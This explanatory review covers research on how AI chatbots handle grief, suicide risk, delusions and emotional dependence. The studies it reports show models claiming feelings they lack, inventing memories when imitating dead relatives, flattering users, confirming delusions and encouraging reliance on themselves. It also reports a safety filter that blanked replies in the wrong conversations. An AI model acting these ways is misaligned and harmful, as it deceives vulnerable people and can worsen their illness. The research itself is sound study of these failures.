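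| "If you tell me what she liked to wear, I can make a short list for whoever goes in." | It lets the writer stick to the task or talk about her. | "Let's put the clothes aside. What's your favourite memory of her?" |

The reply gives advice in its third sentence, which would be too soon if the message had said only that she died. But the writer has a deadline, and sympathy alone would not help them deal with the wardrobe. The question about a favourite memory distracts them from a task they are trying to finish, though they might welcome it next week.

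"I'm so sorry" is a stock phrase, but a harmless one. The bereaved parents objected to remarks that explained or belittled the death, and "I'm so sorry" doesn't do either.

### What tests of grief messages have found

#### Ordinary grief and therapy

In the largest test, models mostly avoided treating recent grief as a disorder. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, gave 41 models 19 cases, one of which described uncomplicated grief three weeks after the death of a spouse. Each case came in three versions, written as if by a clinician, a relative or the person concerned. The researchers then asked either what the model would recommend or a yes/no question about one kind of treatment, such as therapy. Another model listed the treatments in each reply, and it agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other.

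Models recommended complicated grief therapy, a treatment for prolonged grief, in 6% of answers to the open question. They recommended it in 27% of answers to the open question and the therapy question combined, which implies a rate of nearly half for the therapy question alone. However, 211 of the 246 replies that mentioned this therapy said that it wasn't needed yet or would make sense only if the grief persisted. The other 35, about one in twenty of all 738 replies, mentioned it without such a condition.

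This is reassuring about the advice, but Flathers and colleagues didn't measure tone, and a reply can be right about therapy and still open with "At least she's at peace." They also found that models told relatives and patients to consult a professional in 95% of replies, but that average comes mostly from cases of mental illness, so it is weak evidence of how often models gave the widowed person that advice.

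#### Religion

Models seem to bring up religion less often than many people expect. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) asked 27 models 150 personal and ethical questions that didn't mention religion. Ten were about grief, including how to support a mother who has lost her child. Only about 8% of the answers referred to religion at all, counting even suggestions to meditate.

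The researchers had surveyed 1,125 US adults about a larger set of questions and kept those with the widest gap between what people expected and what models wrote, so a low score was almost guaranteed. The paper's results section also lists grief among the higher-scoring themes, while its discussion lists it among the lowest, so the paper doesn't show whether models are more or less likely to mention religion to people who are grieving.

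Leaving religion out may sometimes be kinder, since many of the remarks that hurt the bereaved parents invoked God. But a reply can take religion into account when the user brings it up. If someone writes that the family is sitting shiva, the Jewish week of mourning, visitors are probably already coming to the house, so the model shouldn't suggest "reaching out to friends" as though the user were alone.

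#### Claims of shared feeling

General assistants sometimes write as if they had been hurt themselves. Oliver (2026), in *That Breaks My Heart*, held twelve conversations with each of four assistants in October 2025. In one, he said that a wild parakeet that used to visit his family's balcony had gone missing. Microsoft's Copilot wrote "That breaks my heart", and ChatGPT wrote that one detail "makes my heart ache a little". But when Oliver asked in another conversation whether they had ever felt disappointed in themselves, all four said they didn't have emotions or experiences as people do.

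Some claims were subtler. Copilot wrote that "our minds reach for explanations", and "our" includes the model among the people who do this. Claude's phrase "That's heartbreaking" describes the event and makes a weaker claim about the speaker.

A missing bird differs from a death in the family, and Oliver steered the conversations towards whatever seemed likely to draw out empathy. His examples therefore show that assistants can claim heartbreak, but not how often they do so to mourners. Such claims may be especially risky in bereavement, because people value comfort from someone who has been through a loss, and the claims falsely suggest that the model has.

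#### Silver linings

Almajed and ALdayel (2025), in *Incongruent Positivity*, compared a model's replies to Reddit posts with the top-ranked human replies, looking for positivity that was dismissive, minimising or unrealistic. The model's replies showed it more often, particularly in a group of posts about grief and stress. This is weak evidence about how current assistants speak to grieving people, because the model was Llama 3.2 1B, small enough to run on a phone, and the group combined bereavement with everyday stress, such as an overwhelming week at work.

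A better test might specify what a particular mourner needs. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) includes a scenario about a man whose partner miscarried three months earlier. Everyone has looked after her, and he isn't sure he is entitled to grieve. He wants someone to tell him that his grief counts, without offering strategies or sending him back to support her. A reply that followed the common template of paraphrase, validation and advice could start well but then disappoint him by giving advice, even if the advice was sensible.

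### When the model speaks as the dead person

Some people ask a model to imitate the person they have lost. Morris and Brubaker (2024) call such systems "generative ghosts" in their paper of that name, and others call them griefbots or deadbots. The user supplies descriptions, old messages or sometimes voice recordings. The model then drops its usual assistant's tone and writes as a grandmother or a brother, with that person's endearments and habits of speech.

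#### How close the imitation feels

In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 bereaved people each chat with two AI ghosts of someone they had lost, for about 20 minutes per ghost. One ghost spoke as the dead person, and the other talked about them in the third person, like a family archivist. GPT-4 wrote the messages based on the participant's description of the person, and a researcher checked them before passing them on.

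Participants usually felt closer to the first-person ghost than to the archivist. One said the ghost gave her "the closure I needed so bad", though another found it "almost too real" and preferred the archivist. Several people still spoke to the archivist as if it were the person who had died, including one man who called it "Grandpa" and asked whether he was on the right path. A disclaimer or a change of pronoun may therefore do little to stop mourners from treating a model this way.

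Participants cared more about the voice than about the facts. One man lost all sense of his stepfather after a single greeting his stepfather would never have used, even though the biographical details were right. Another participant complained that the messages were long and dry, more like email than texting, which suggests that the assistant's usual style remained. The ghost asked one woman, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" She wondered how it had known to bring that up, but the question would suit almost anyone, so some of the likeness probably came from the mourners themselves.

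#### Relief and altered memories

Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a simulation for between one month and two years. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general chatbot, so people don't need a specialised product to do this. Most reported relief. One woman felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the simulated grandmother, she felt forgiven, though she knew it wasn't real. Another woman had told a friend about her grandfather's death, and the friend told her to move forward.

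Users also changed how their simulations of dead people behaved. One woman corrected her simulated father when he didn't sound right, but said she was gradually forgetting how stern her real father had been, because she didn't want him to be like that.

The bot can also add details to the past. When a woman showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph, it replied that the day had been windy and that the woman had wrapped her own scarf around her grandmother's neck. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the bot had invented it, and the only person who could have told her was dead. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) reports that the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward named this problem "mnemonic distortion" in a paper that November. Family stories also distort memory, but language models are designed to produce plausible details, which are hard to reject when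 they are about one's grandmother. The bot could keep the grandmother's voice and avoid inventing memories by asking, "What do you remember about that day?"

#### Does it help people grieve or keep them from it?

Nora Lindemann, a technology ethicist quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Would you chat with an AI ghost of a deceased loved one?*, fears that users "don't need to adjust to a world without this person". In terms of the dual process model, the danger would be that someone keeps returning to the dead person and never deals with the changes in their own life.

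The idea of continuing bonds supports the case for griefbots. If talking to a photograph can be part of healthy mourning, getting a reply doesn't obviously make it unhealthy. Some therapists who treat prolonged grief already ask patients to imagine a conversation with the dead person and speak both parts, though the therapist is present and every word comes from the patient. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) cites a paper that argues against restricting griefbots and has "affective paternalism" in its title. The phrase suggests the reasonable objection that outsiders shouldn't decide how competent adults may mourn.

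*Beloved Afterlives* (2026) accepts that research on continuing bonds gives reason not to assume that conversations with griefbots are unhealthy. But it points out that a commercial product brings a company into the relationship, with its subscription terms, moderation and stored data. If the company closes or changes the model, the user may lose the dead person's voice a second time. The dead person may never have agreed to this, and one relative may hate what another finds consoling. Letting users decide for themselves is also much harder to justify when they are children. *Mental Health Professionals' Views on Artificial Intelligence as an Aide for Children* raises the concern that griefbots could make children prone to complex, long-term grief.

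The recent user studies offer decent evidence of comfort in the moment but almost none about prolonged attachment. According to Westword, all 16 of Manning and colleagues' participants said they would use the technology again, and nearly all worried about its effect on other grieving people. Their willingness to return doesn't show whether it would serve them as a good memorial or become a bad habit. Ten of the 16 had chosen a grandparent, none had chosen a spouse or a child, and only two had lost the person within the past year. Li and Lan interviewed only people who had continued for at least a month, so they wouldn't have met anyone who stopped in distress after a week.

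Neither team measured grief symptoms over time or compared users with similar mourners who had no bot. Even that comparison could mislead, because people with the strongest yearning may be the most likely both to build a bot and to develop prolonged grief. A trial that assigned people to use a bot or not could separate the bot's effect from that of yearning, though it would need careful safeguards.

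Li and Lan also noticed that a bot's mistakes could protect its user. An illogical answer or a false memory often reminded people that the bot was not the person it imitated, although one man attributed his simulated uncle's mistakes to old age. More accurate imitations will provide fewer of these reminders.

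## What happens to the tone when someone shows signs of serious illness or suicide?

When someone tells a chatbot that they are thinking about suicide, its tone usually shifts again, from sympathy to safety language. It asks whether the user is in danger, gives a crisis line number and urges them to contact a professional or someone they trust. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations that opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. All 17 recommended outside help, and 99.7% of the time they did so in the first reply. Nearly all of these referrals named a specific service, and in 73% of first replies the chatbots also asked about the user's safety.

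Some models drop this register as quickly as they adopt it. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis lines for the US and the UK. When the simulated user said they would rather keep talking to Claude, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." Claude still checked whether the user was safe but did not mention outside help again.

### How crisis workers talk

Crisis counsellors learn to ask directly about suicide, though people often avoid the word for fear of planting the idea. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that such questions don't cause suicidal thoughts in clinical settings and may reduce them. A widely used course called "Question, Persuade, Refer" teaches laypeople to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect them to it.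 Persuading mostly means finding out what keeps the person from accepting help.

Counsellors also stay in the conversation and make a safety plan with the person. The plan is a short list of warning signs, things that have helped before, people to call and ways to make the person's surroundings safer.

Suppose someone writes, "Everyone would be better off without me. And don't give me a hotline, I tried that." A scripted reply would be, "I'm sorry you're feeling this way. Please contact a crisis line or a mental health professional." A counsellor might write, "I'm glad you told me. Are you thinking about killing yourself? And what happened when you called?" The person may have given up after a long wait, or feared that the police would come. Someone who gave up waiting might be able to use a text service, or a friend could sit with them while they call again.

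Delusions need a different response because the user's explanation of events may itself be a symptom. Clinicians aim for what *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) calls "non-collusive empathy". They acknowledge how the experience feels to the person without agreeing with the belief, and steer towards coping, safety and professional care. They also avoid blunt contradiction, which can make the person defensive and end the conversation. If a user writes that his neighbours are sending messages through the radiator and that he hasn't slept for three nights, a model could reply, "That sounds frightening, and three nights without sleep would wear anyone down. I don't think your neighbours are doing this, but I think you need help today. Who could be with you?"

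### What models do once they recognise a crisis

Early chatbots gave less thorough answers about suicide than current ones do. For *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, Campbell, Babb and colleagues (2025) asked several chatbots questions worded as a teenager might ask about a friend, first in spring 2023 and again in summer 2024. The later replies covered warning signs and resources more fully and put more emphasis on 988, the US crisis line, but the set of chatbots had changed between the two rounds. The researchers also used a word-counting program to score the replies for emotional tone and "authenticity" (how spontaneous or guarded the wording seems). These scores measure vocabulary, so they can't show whether a frightened teenager would find a reply sincere.

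Models still depend heavily on explicit wording. The company Mpathic tested them in 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, designed by 50 clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. They did worse on eating disorders, where a user may present a dangerous habit as discipline or fitness. In those conversations, a model may keep its usual encouraging tone throughout.

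*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, examines how models reply once they have recognized that someone may be at risk. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they also revised a language model's draft list of what a good reply should do, and gave each item a weight. A reply's score is the weight of the items it satisfies as a percentage of the total weight. Three language models judged the replies of 25 models, and at least one judge was also among the models tested. The median model scored 71.4% overall and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%.

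| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model on this item |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The disclaimer row matters less than the gap between compassion and de-escalation, because the software that drafted the lists put a disclaimer item in every one, and clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply met it. Several models passed over 85% of the compassion items but fewer than half of the de-escalation items, a pattern Rein and colleagues call "warmth without intervention". Replies scored little better when the user was already acting on a plan to harm themselves (71.9%) than when they were still planning to (70.0%).

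Models missed at least one of the clinicians' items about getting help in 35.3% of the conversations where they fully recognised the crisis. TIME's report on the study, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), slightly overstates the problem in its summary, which said that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources". The researchers examined 200 of these incomplete conversations and found that 94.5% contained some route to human help, although it was sometimes generic or missing from the final reply. Combining the two figures suggests that models offered no route in about 2% of the conversations where they fully recognised the crisis. This fits Nepal and colleagues' finding that first referrals were nearly universal.

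The models seemed capable of better replies than they gave. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of them a reply that satisfied an item they had missed from a clinician's list. For 85% of the missed weight, the model could tell which reply met the item once it saw the item's wording, but had not chosen that reply as the better message to send. Models often defended leaving the item out, particularly when it concerned getting help. They may sometimes have been right, since the list is a clinician's judgement about what one situation needs.

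Long replies also had an advantage. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, against 320 for the typical model, and it fell from first to seventh after an adjustment for length. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a safety plan takes many words. But the test gives full credit for advice near the end of a long reply, which someone in acute distress might never reach.

### When the script closes the conversation

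Judd and colleagues measured whether a model encourages the user to keep talking. In July 2025, 43 US therapists and trainees played fictional clients, paraphrasing seven prepared statements in each conversation. Each statement disclosed one risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. After each reply from OLMo-2-32b, a fully open model, the participants marked whether the model named the risk, expressed empathy, encouraged the user to seek support, gave a specific resource and invited the user to say more.

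The model expressed empathy and suggested seeking support in nearly all of its 829 replies. It gave a specific resource in 41% and invited further discussion in only 14%. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of such an invitation fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% at the seventh turn. As the model became less likely to invite discussion, it became more likely to name the risk, which is roughly the opposite of what a counsellor would do.

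Each turn made the conversation longer and added a risk factor, and there were no equally long conversations without risk for comparison, so the decline may be partly an effect of length. The decline was also found in only one model, which is now old, and current chatbots behave differently in one important respect. After the user refused help, every chatbot that Nepal and colleagues tested, except the three most persistent, offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of its replies.

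These chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending that help. The simulated user turned down each referral, up to ten times, with lines such as "you're the only one I can actually talk to". Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. Chatbots that stopped sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80). Gatekeeper courses such as Question, Persuade, Refer instead teach helpers to connect the person with others.

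After the user changed the subject to medieval history, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about their safety in only 0.7% of its replies. Persistence alone isn't good crisis care either. The four Claude models asked about safety in almost every reply while the user was refusing help, but they seldom suggested contacting anyone else. Chatbots rarely tried to find out why the user was refusing. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what was getting in the way.

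In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer chatbot gave up sooner. Whether that is a step backwards depends on what it does instead, and Nepal and colleagues accept that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Repeating the same phone number a tenth time probably achieves little. Asking "What puts you off calling?" keeps the conversation on outside help without repeating the script, and the answer could change what the chatbot recommends. The experiment couldn't show whether asking this works, because the simulated user always refused in the same prepared words and never explained why.

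#### How people receive the script

Some people probably feel rejected when a warm conversation suddenly turns into a list of phone numbers. Judd and colleagues argue that a chatbot's withdrawal could come across as stigma, since people often choose chatbots because they seem private and non-judgemental. But therapists rated the replies in that study, and no one in crisis read them. The other tests of crisis replies described here used simulated or scripted users, so they can't show whether real people feel dismissed.

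Other evidence is indirect. Nepal and colleagues note that most people who see a crisis line while searching online about suicide don't call it, and that many patients miss follow-up care after leaving an emergency department. Referrals often fail, but the reason could just as well be cost, fear or dislike of the phone as hurt feelings. To test whether hurt feelings play a part, a study would need to ask people how a reply affected them and check whether they contacted anyone afterwards.

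The most abrupt change of tone is no reply at all. In Rein and colleagues' test, one model returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. This happened in 34.2% of conversations with escalating agitation but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide, so the filter mostly blocked the wrong conversations. A test that counts refusals as safe would have scored every empty reply as safe.

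Instead of giving a phone number, an AI model can involve someone the user already knows. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT can notify if the user may need support. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone in crisis could have difficulty setting it up. Most people who benefit from it will probably have to choose a contact while they are well.

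### When the warmth carries on

A chatbot can also stay warm and agreeable while the user gets worse. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) calls one version of this a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. Each reply looks supportive, but together the replies strengthen the process behind the user's illness. For example, a user in a manic episode might say that she feels brilliant on three hours' sleep. The model praises her energy, then her business idea, and a few turns later helps her write a resignation letter.

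The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 30 kinds of user, combining five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed. Each simulated user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, 810 conversations in total. Claude models then scored how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

Higher scores are worse, and they rose as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. Newer models generally did better than older ones, except in the Grok family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. Claude judged its own replies in that comparison, but Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 1.9 when GPT-5 simulated the user and judged the replies.

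In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies were about 0.4 points less concerning for at least five turns. The improvement was small, but it came from changing a single message, so a model that responds well at the first warning sign may also give less concerning replies later.

These scores don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke failures. Clinicians' ratings also agreed only moderately with the automatic ones (a correlation of 0.49) and even less with each other (0.41). Obsessive-compulsive disorder got the lowest, and therefore best, scores of the five vulnerabilities. The models may have handled it better, or a reassuring answer may look harmless in a ten-turn conversation even if it feeds a compulsion over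 several months.

#### Delusions

Dohnány and colleagues argue that a user and a chatbot can amplify each other's beliefs, and they use simulations to show that this is possible. Aquilina and colleagues tested what happens to safety advice when a distressed user is also delusional. They paired each delusional conversation with one in which the user was equally distressed but not delusional. In the last four of the 16 turns, the user disclosed self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone.

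When asked to assess the user, the models rated the user as at least moderately distressed almost equally often with and without the delusion, but some acted on that distress much less when the delusion was present. OLMo-3-7B directed the user to help at least once during the final phase in 66% of ordinary conversations but only 22% of delusional ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 largely avoided this problem, confirming the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41 to 61% for the four open models. Although the two were similarly safe, Claude Haiku 4.5 was considerably more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5.

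Accepting the user's premise seems to be a particular danger in delusional conversations. Long runs of it correlated with fewer safety interventions there (−0.44), but with slightly more in conversations about ordinary distress. Long runs of emotional validation correlated with fewer interventions equally in both kinds of conversation, so validation may also carry a risk if the model does nothing else for several turns.

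For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent the same 30 messages to 15 models in late 2025. The messages cover a simulated month, one per day, in which a stressed and sleepless man gradually becomes psychotic. Four raters judged when each model began to treat the messages as possible signs of illness.

Claude Haiku 4.5 settled on a clinical view of the man's condition on day 3, when the signs were still mild, and told him to stop talking to it and seek professional help. It gave some version of that advice on 28 of the 30 days. GPT-5.1 Instant settled on a clinical view by day 21 and stayed supportive, but never suggested that he take a break from it. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never reached a clinical view. Those four gave more emotional support as the man deteriorated, but did not adapt their advice to his condition. The finding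 that their emotional support increased is tentative because the raters often disagreed about how to score it.

Claude Opus 4.5 remained supportive, but on 23 days it also recommended stepping back, which suggests that a model can be firm without turning cold. Each model had only one such conversation, though, and the man kept writing no matter what the model said. A real user told on day 3 to stop might well have moved to a more agreeable chatbot.

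### Cases and lawsuits

Reports of real harm mix allegations made in lawsuits, transcripts of what users and chatbots wrote, and court findings that settle particular legal questions.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. She had told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. Her parents had noticed her anxiety and poor sleep but attributed them to job hunting. The case shows how much can depend on a chatbot's response when someone tells no one else, though it doesn't show whether a different response would have saved her.

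Campbell and colleagues write that a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after encouragement from a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters. Aquilina and colleagues are more cautious, citing a filing from his mother's lawsuit against the company and marking its allegations as "not adjudicated". Their description is better because a filing describes what one side hopes to prove.

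Even a court ruling may not settle what part a chatbot played. Aquilina and colleagues also cite press coverage of a man sentenced to nine years in Britain in 2023 over a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II that a chatbot had encouraged. The criminal case established his guilt, but it did not decide whether he would have acted without the chatbot or whether the company was liable.

By February 2026, a California court had combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to file more. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. As the defendant, it has an interest in saying so, but the point is reasonable. Published transcript extracts can also leave out relevant circumstances, whichever side chose them.

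A full transcript could show whether the model asked about suicide, dropped the subject or endorsed a delusion, but it would not establish cause, because illness, drug use and events outside the chat may also have contributed. Morrin and colleagues (2026) propose that people donate their transcripts, with consent, so that researchers can link them to health records. They also want studies to measure users' certainty about a belief, their openness to evidence against it and their sleep after a conversation.

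## Do these conversations help people, harm them or make them dependent?

The effects depend mostly on the kind of product. Chatbots built for treatment have reduced people's symptoms over several weeks, at least compared with being on a waiting list. In trials of general assistants and companion apps, researchers have sometimes found small changes in people's moods, attachment and attitudes to others, but no lasting gain in wellbeing. Heavy users tend to be lonelier than light users, but the reason is much harder to establish.

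### Tools built for treatment

The best results come from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College designed for therapy. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and the rest to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it as they liked for another four. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) mentions only the 106 participants who received the chatbot.

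After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting group, on a scale from 0 to 27. The standardised difference between the groups was about 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, around 0.8 for anxiety and between 0.6 and 0.8 for eating concerns, depending on when the researchers measured symptoms. These are large effects for any treatment. Participants said they trusted Therabot about as much as people trust a mental health professional.

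A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, though, because people who know that help is coming may put off other ways of feeling better, and nobody was prompting them every day to think about their mood. The trial therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the therapy in the messages and how much from the daily attention. Heinz and colleagues also didn't vary the chatbot's tone. Staff monitored the conversations, which doesn't happen when someone uses a general assistant.

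Flourish, a wellbeing app for people who aren't necessarily ill, has a chatbot called Sunnie that holds short conversations and then suggests an exercise. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), researchers gave the app for six weeks to students at three US institutions, who reported more positive feelings and less loneliness than students on a waiting list. The same caution about waiting lists applies here.

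### Daily use of ChatGPT for a month

Most people who seek emotional support from AI use general assistants, which have no treatment plan. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and MIT, Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 US adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice whose system prompt made it more expressive in intonation and content. They also randomly assigned each participant to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice.

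The differences between these groups were tiny. After adjustment for time spent, people who used either voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4. Emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice and 0.11 lower with the engaging one. People assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own, but slightly less dependent. The engaging voice was this trial's closest test of tone, and the results give little reason to think that an expressive manner alone makes people dependent within a month.

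The adjustment for time makes even that result hard to interpret. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. If an engaging voice affects people partly by keeping them talking longer, adjusting for time removes that part of its effect.

Over the month, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether it caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as possible causes.

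The finding that drew most attention was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. But the researchers assigned only the mode and the topic, and people chose how far to go beyond five minutes. The preregistered questions in OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), also concern the effects of voice and topic. Most participants did little more than the minimum, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. A month of use at that level is weak evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours every night.

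### Making the same model warmer or colder

The clearest evidence on tone comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), researchers made five versions of the model Llama 3.1 70B by adding different amounts of a chosen direction to its internal activity, a technique called steering. The versions ranged from one that was formal and distant to one that joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and behaved as though it were invested in the user.

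In an invented example, a user mentions a job interview. The coldest version might reply, "Prepare two examples of past work." A warmer one might reply, "I've had my fingers crossed for you since yesterday! How are the nerves?" The claim about crossing fingers since yesterday is untrue.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the five versions and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Separately, they assigned each person to discuss either emotional topics or UK politics. The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones.

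| Outcome | Warmer versions compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | No reliable difference |
| Feeling understood by it and connected to it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Relying on it between sessions | +2.7 points |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
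| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, general wellbeing) | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health (loneliness, social connection) | No reliable difference (+0.04 standard deviations) |

A month of short chats with a warmer model probably had almost no average effect on emotional health, good or bad. The confidence interval for the effect was narrow, from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations.

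In the first session, people rated the warmer versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, partly because people got used to the warmth and partly because they grew fonder of the colder versions. But their sadness at parting increased over the month.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking", a pattern that psychologists know from research on addiction. They found that 23% of participants grew sadder about parting from the model while enjoying it less. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, or for every 11 when warmth is combined with emotional topics.

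They call this pattern "dependency", which seems too strong. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, and someone can be sad that a thing is ending without depending on it. Emotional reliance in the fuller sense would mean the chatbot was displacing other people or activities, and the social health scores show no sign of that after four weeks.

Attachment was highest with the moderately warm version, at 0.5 on the steering scale from the unmodified model (0) to the warmest (1), and lower with the warmest. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become warmer by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. They place the typical 2025 model at 0.28 on the steering scale and describe it as closest to the version with the greatest effect. However, 0.28 is only just closer to 0.5 than to 0, and the estimate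 is uncertain enough that the true value could be on either side of 0.25, the midpoint between them.

Discussing emotional matters made people rely on the model more than discussing politics did, by 8.6 points, and left them with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group who had only one conversation, people who talked about their feelings for a month were no worse off, while those who talked about politics were a little better off. The researchers therefore suspect that the emotional conversations didn't harm people directly, but kept them from a benefit they could have had otherwise. However, people weren't randomly assigned to the single-conversation and month-long groups.

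### Advice that people follow

Some of the same researchers also studied advice from a general assistant. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk with GPT-4o once, for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

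More than 60% of people followed the advice even when an automatic grader had classed it as highly consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse. The quality of the advice therefore matters, and it was mostly safe. A filter caught potentially harmful replies, 0.09% of the total, before anyone saw them.

Following the advice left people no better off than chatting about a hobby such as gardening or football. Straight after the conversation, wellbeing was 0.09 standard deviations lower in the advice group than in the hobby group, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant than thinking about a hobby. The difference had gone by the follow-up. By then, between 6 and 8% of people in every group had developed noticeably worse symptoms of anxiety or depression.

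Luettgau and colleagues varied how actionable, safety-minded and personalised the advice was, but not its warmth. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the model had flattered them more. This is only a correlation, since users who seek compliments may also be more inclined to follow advice.

#### Agreement without extra warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues studied how advice from AI affects people's other relationships. For three weeks, 1,364 US adults either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or did not use one. The three AIs had the same instructions on tone and differed only in how they treated the user's views. The study complements one by Kirk and colleagues, which varied the AI's warmth.

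People who had the sycophantic version finished less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who had the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 standard deviations), though they spent just as much time with others. They seem to have compared the people in their lives less favorably with the AI. The neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by those people than by the AI, but the gap was only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

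In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version led people to expect that making a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem would take more effort. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough. If many people then don't talk to someone close to them, they lose a chance to hear from somebody who might disagree. That chance matters because, as Stanford reported, agreement can also leave users surer that they were right and less empathetic.

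These effects are small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Developers face a challenge because people like the sycophantic version, which causes these effects. When another 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

#### Five days of relationship advice

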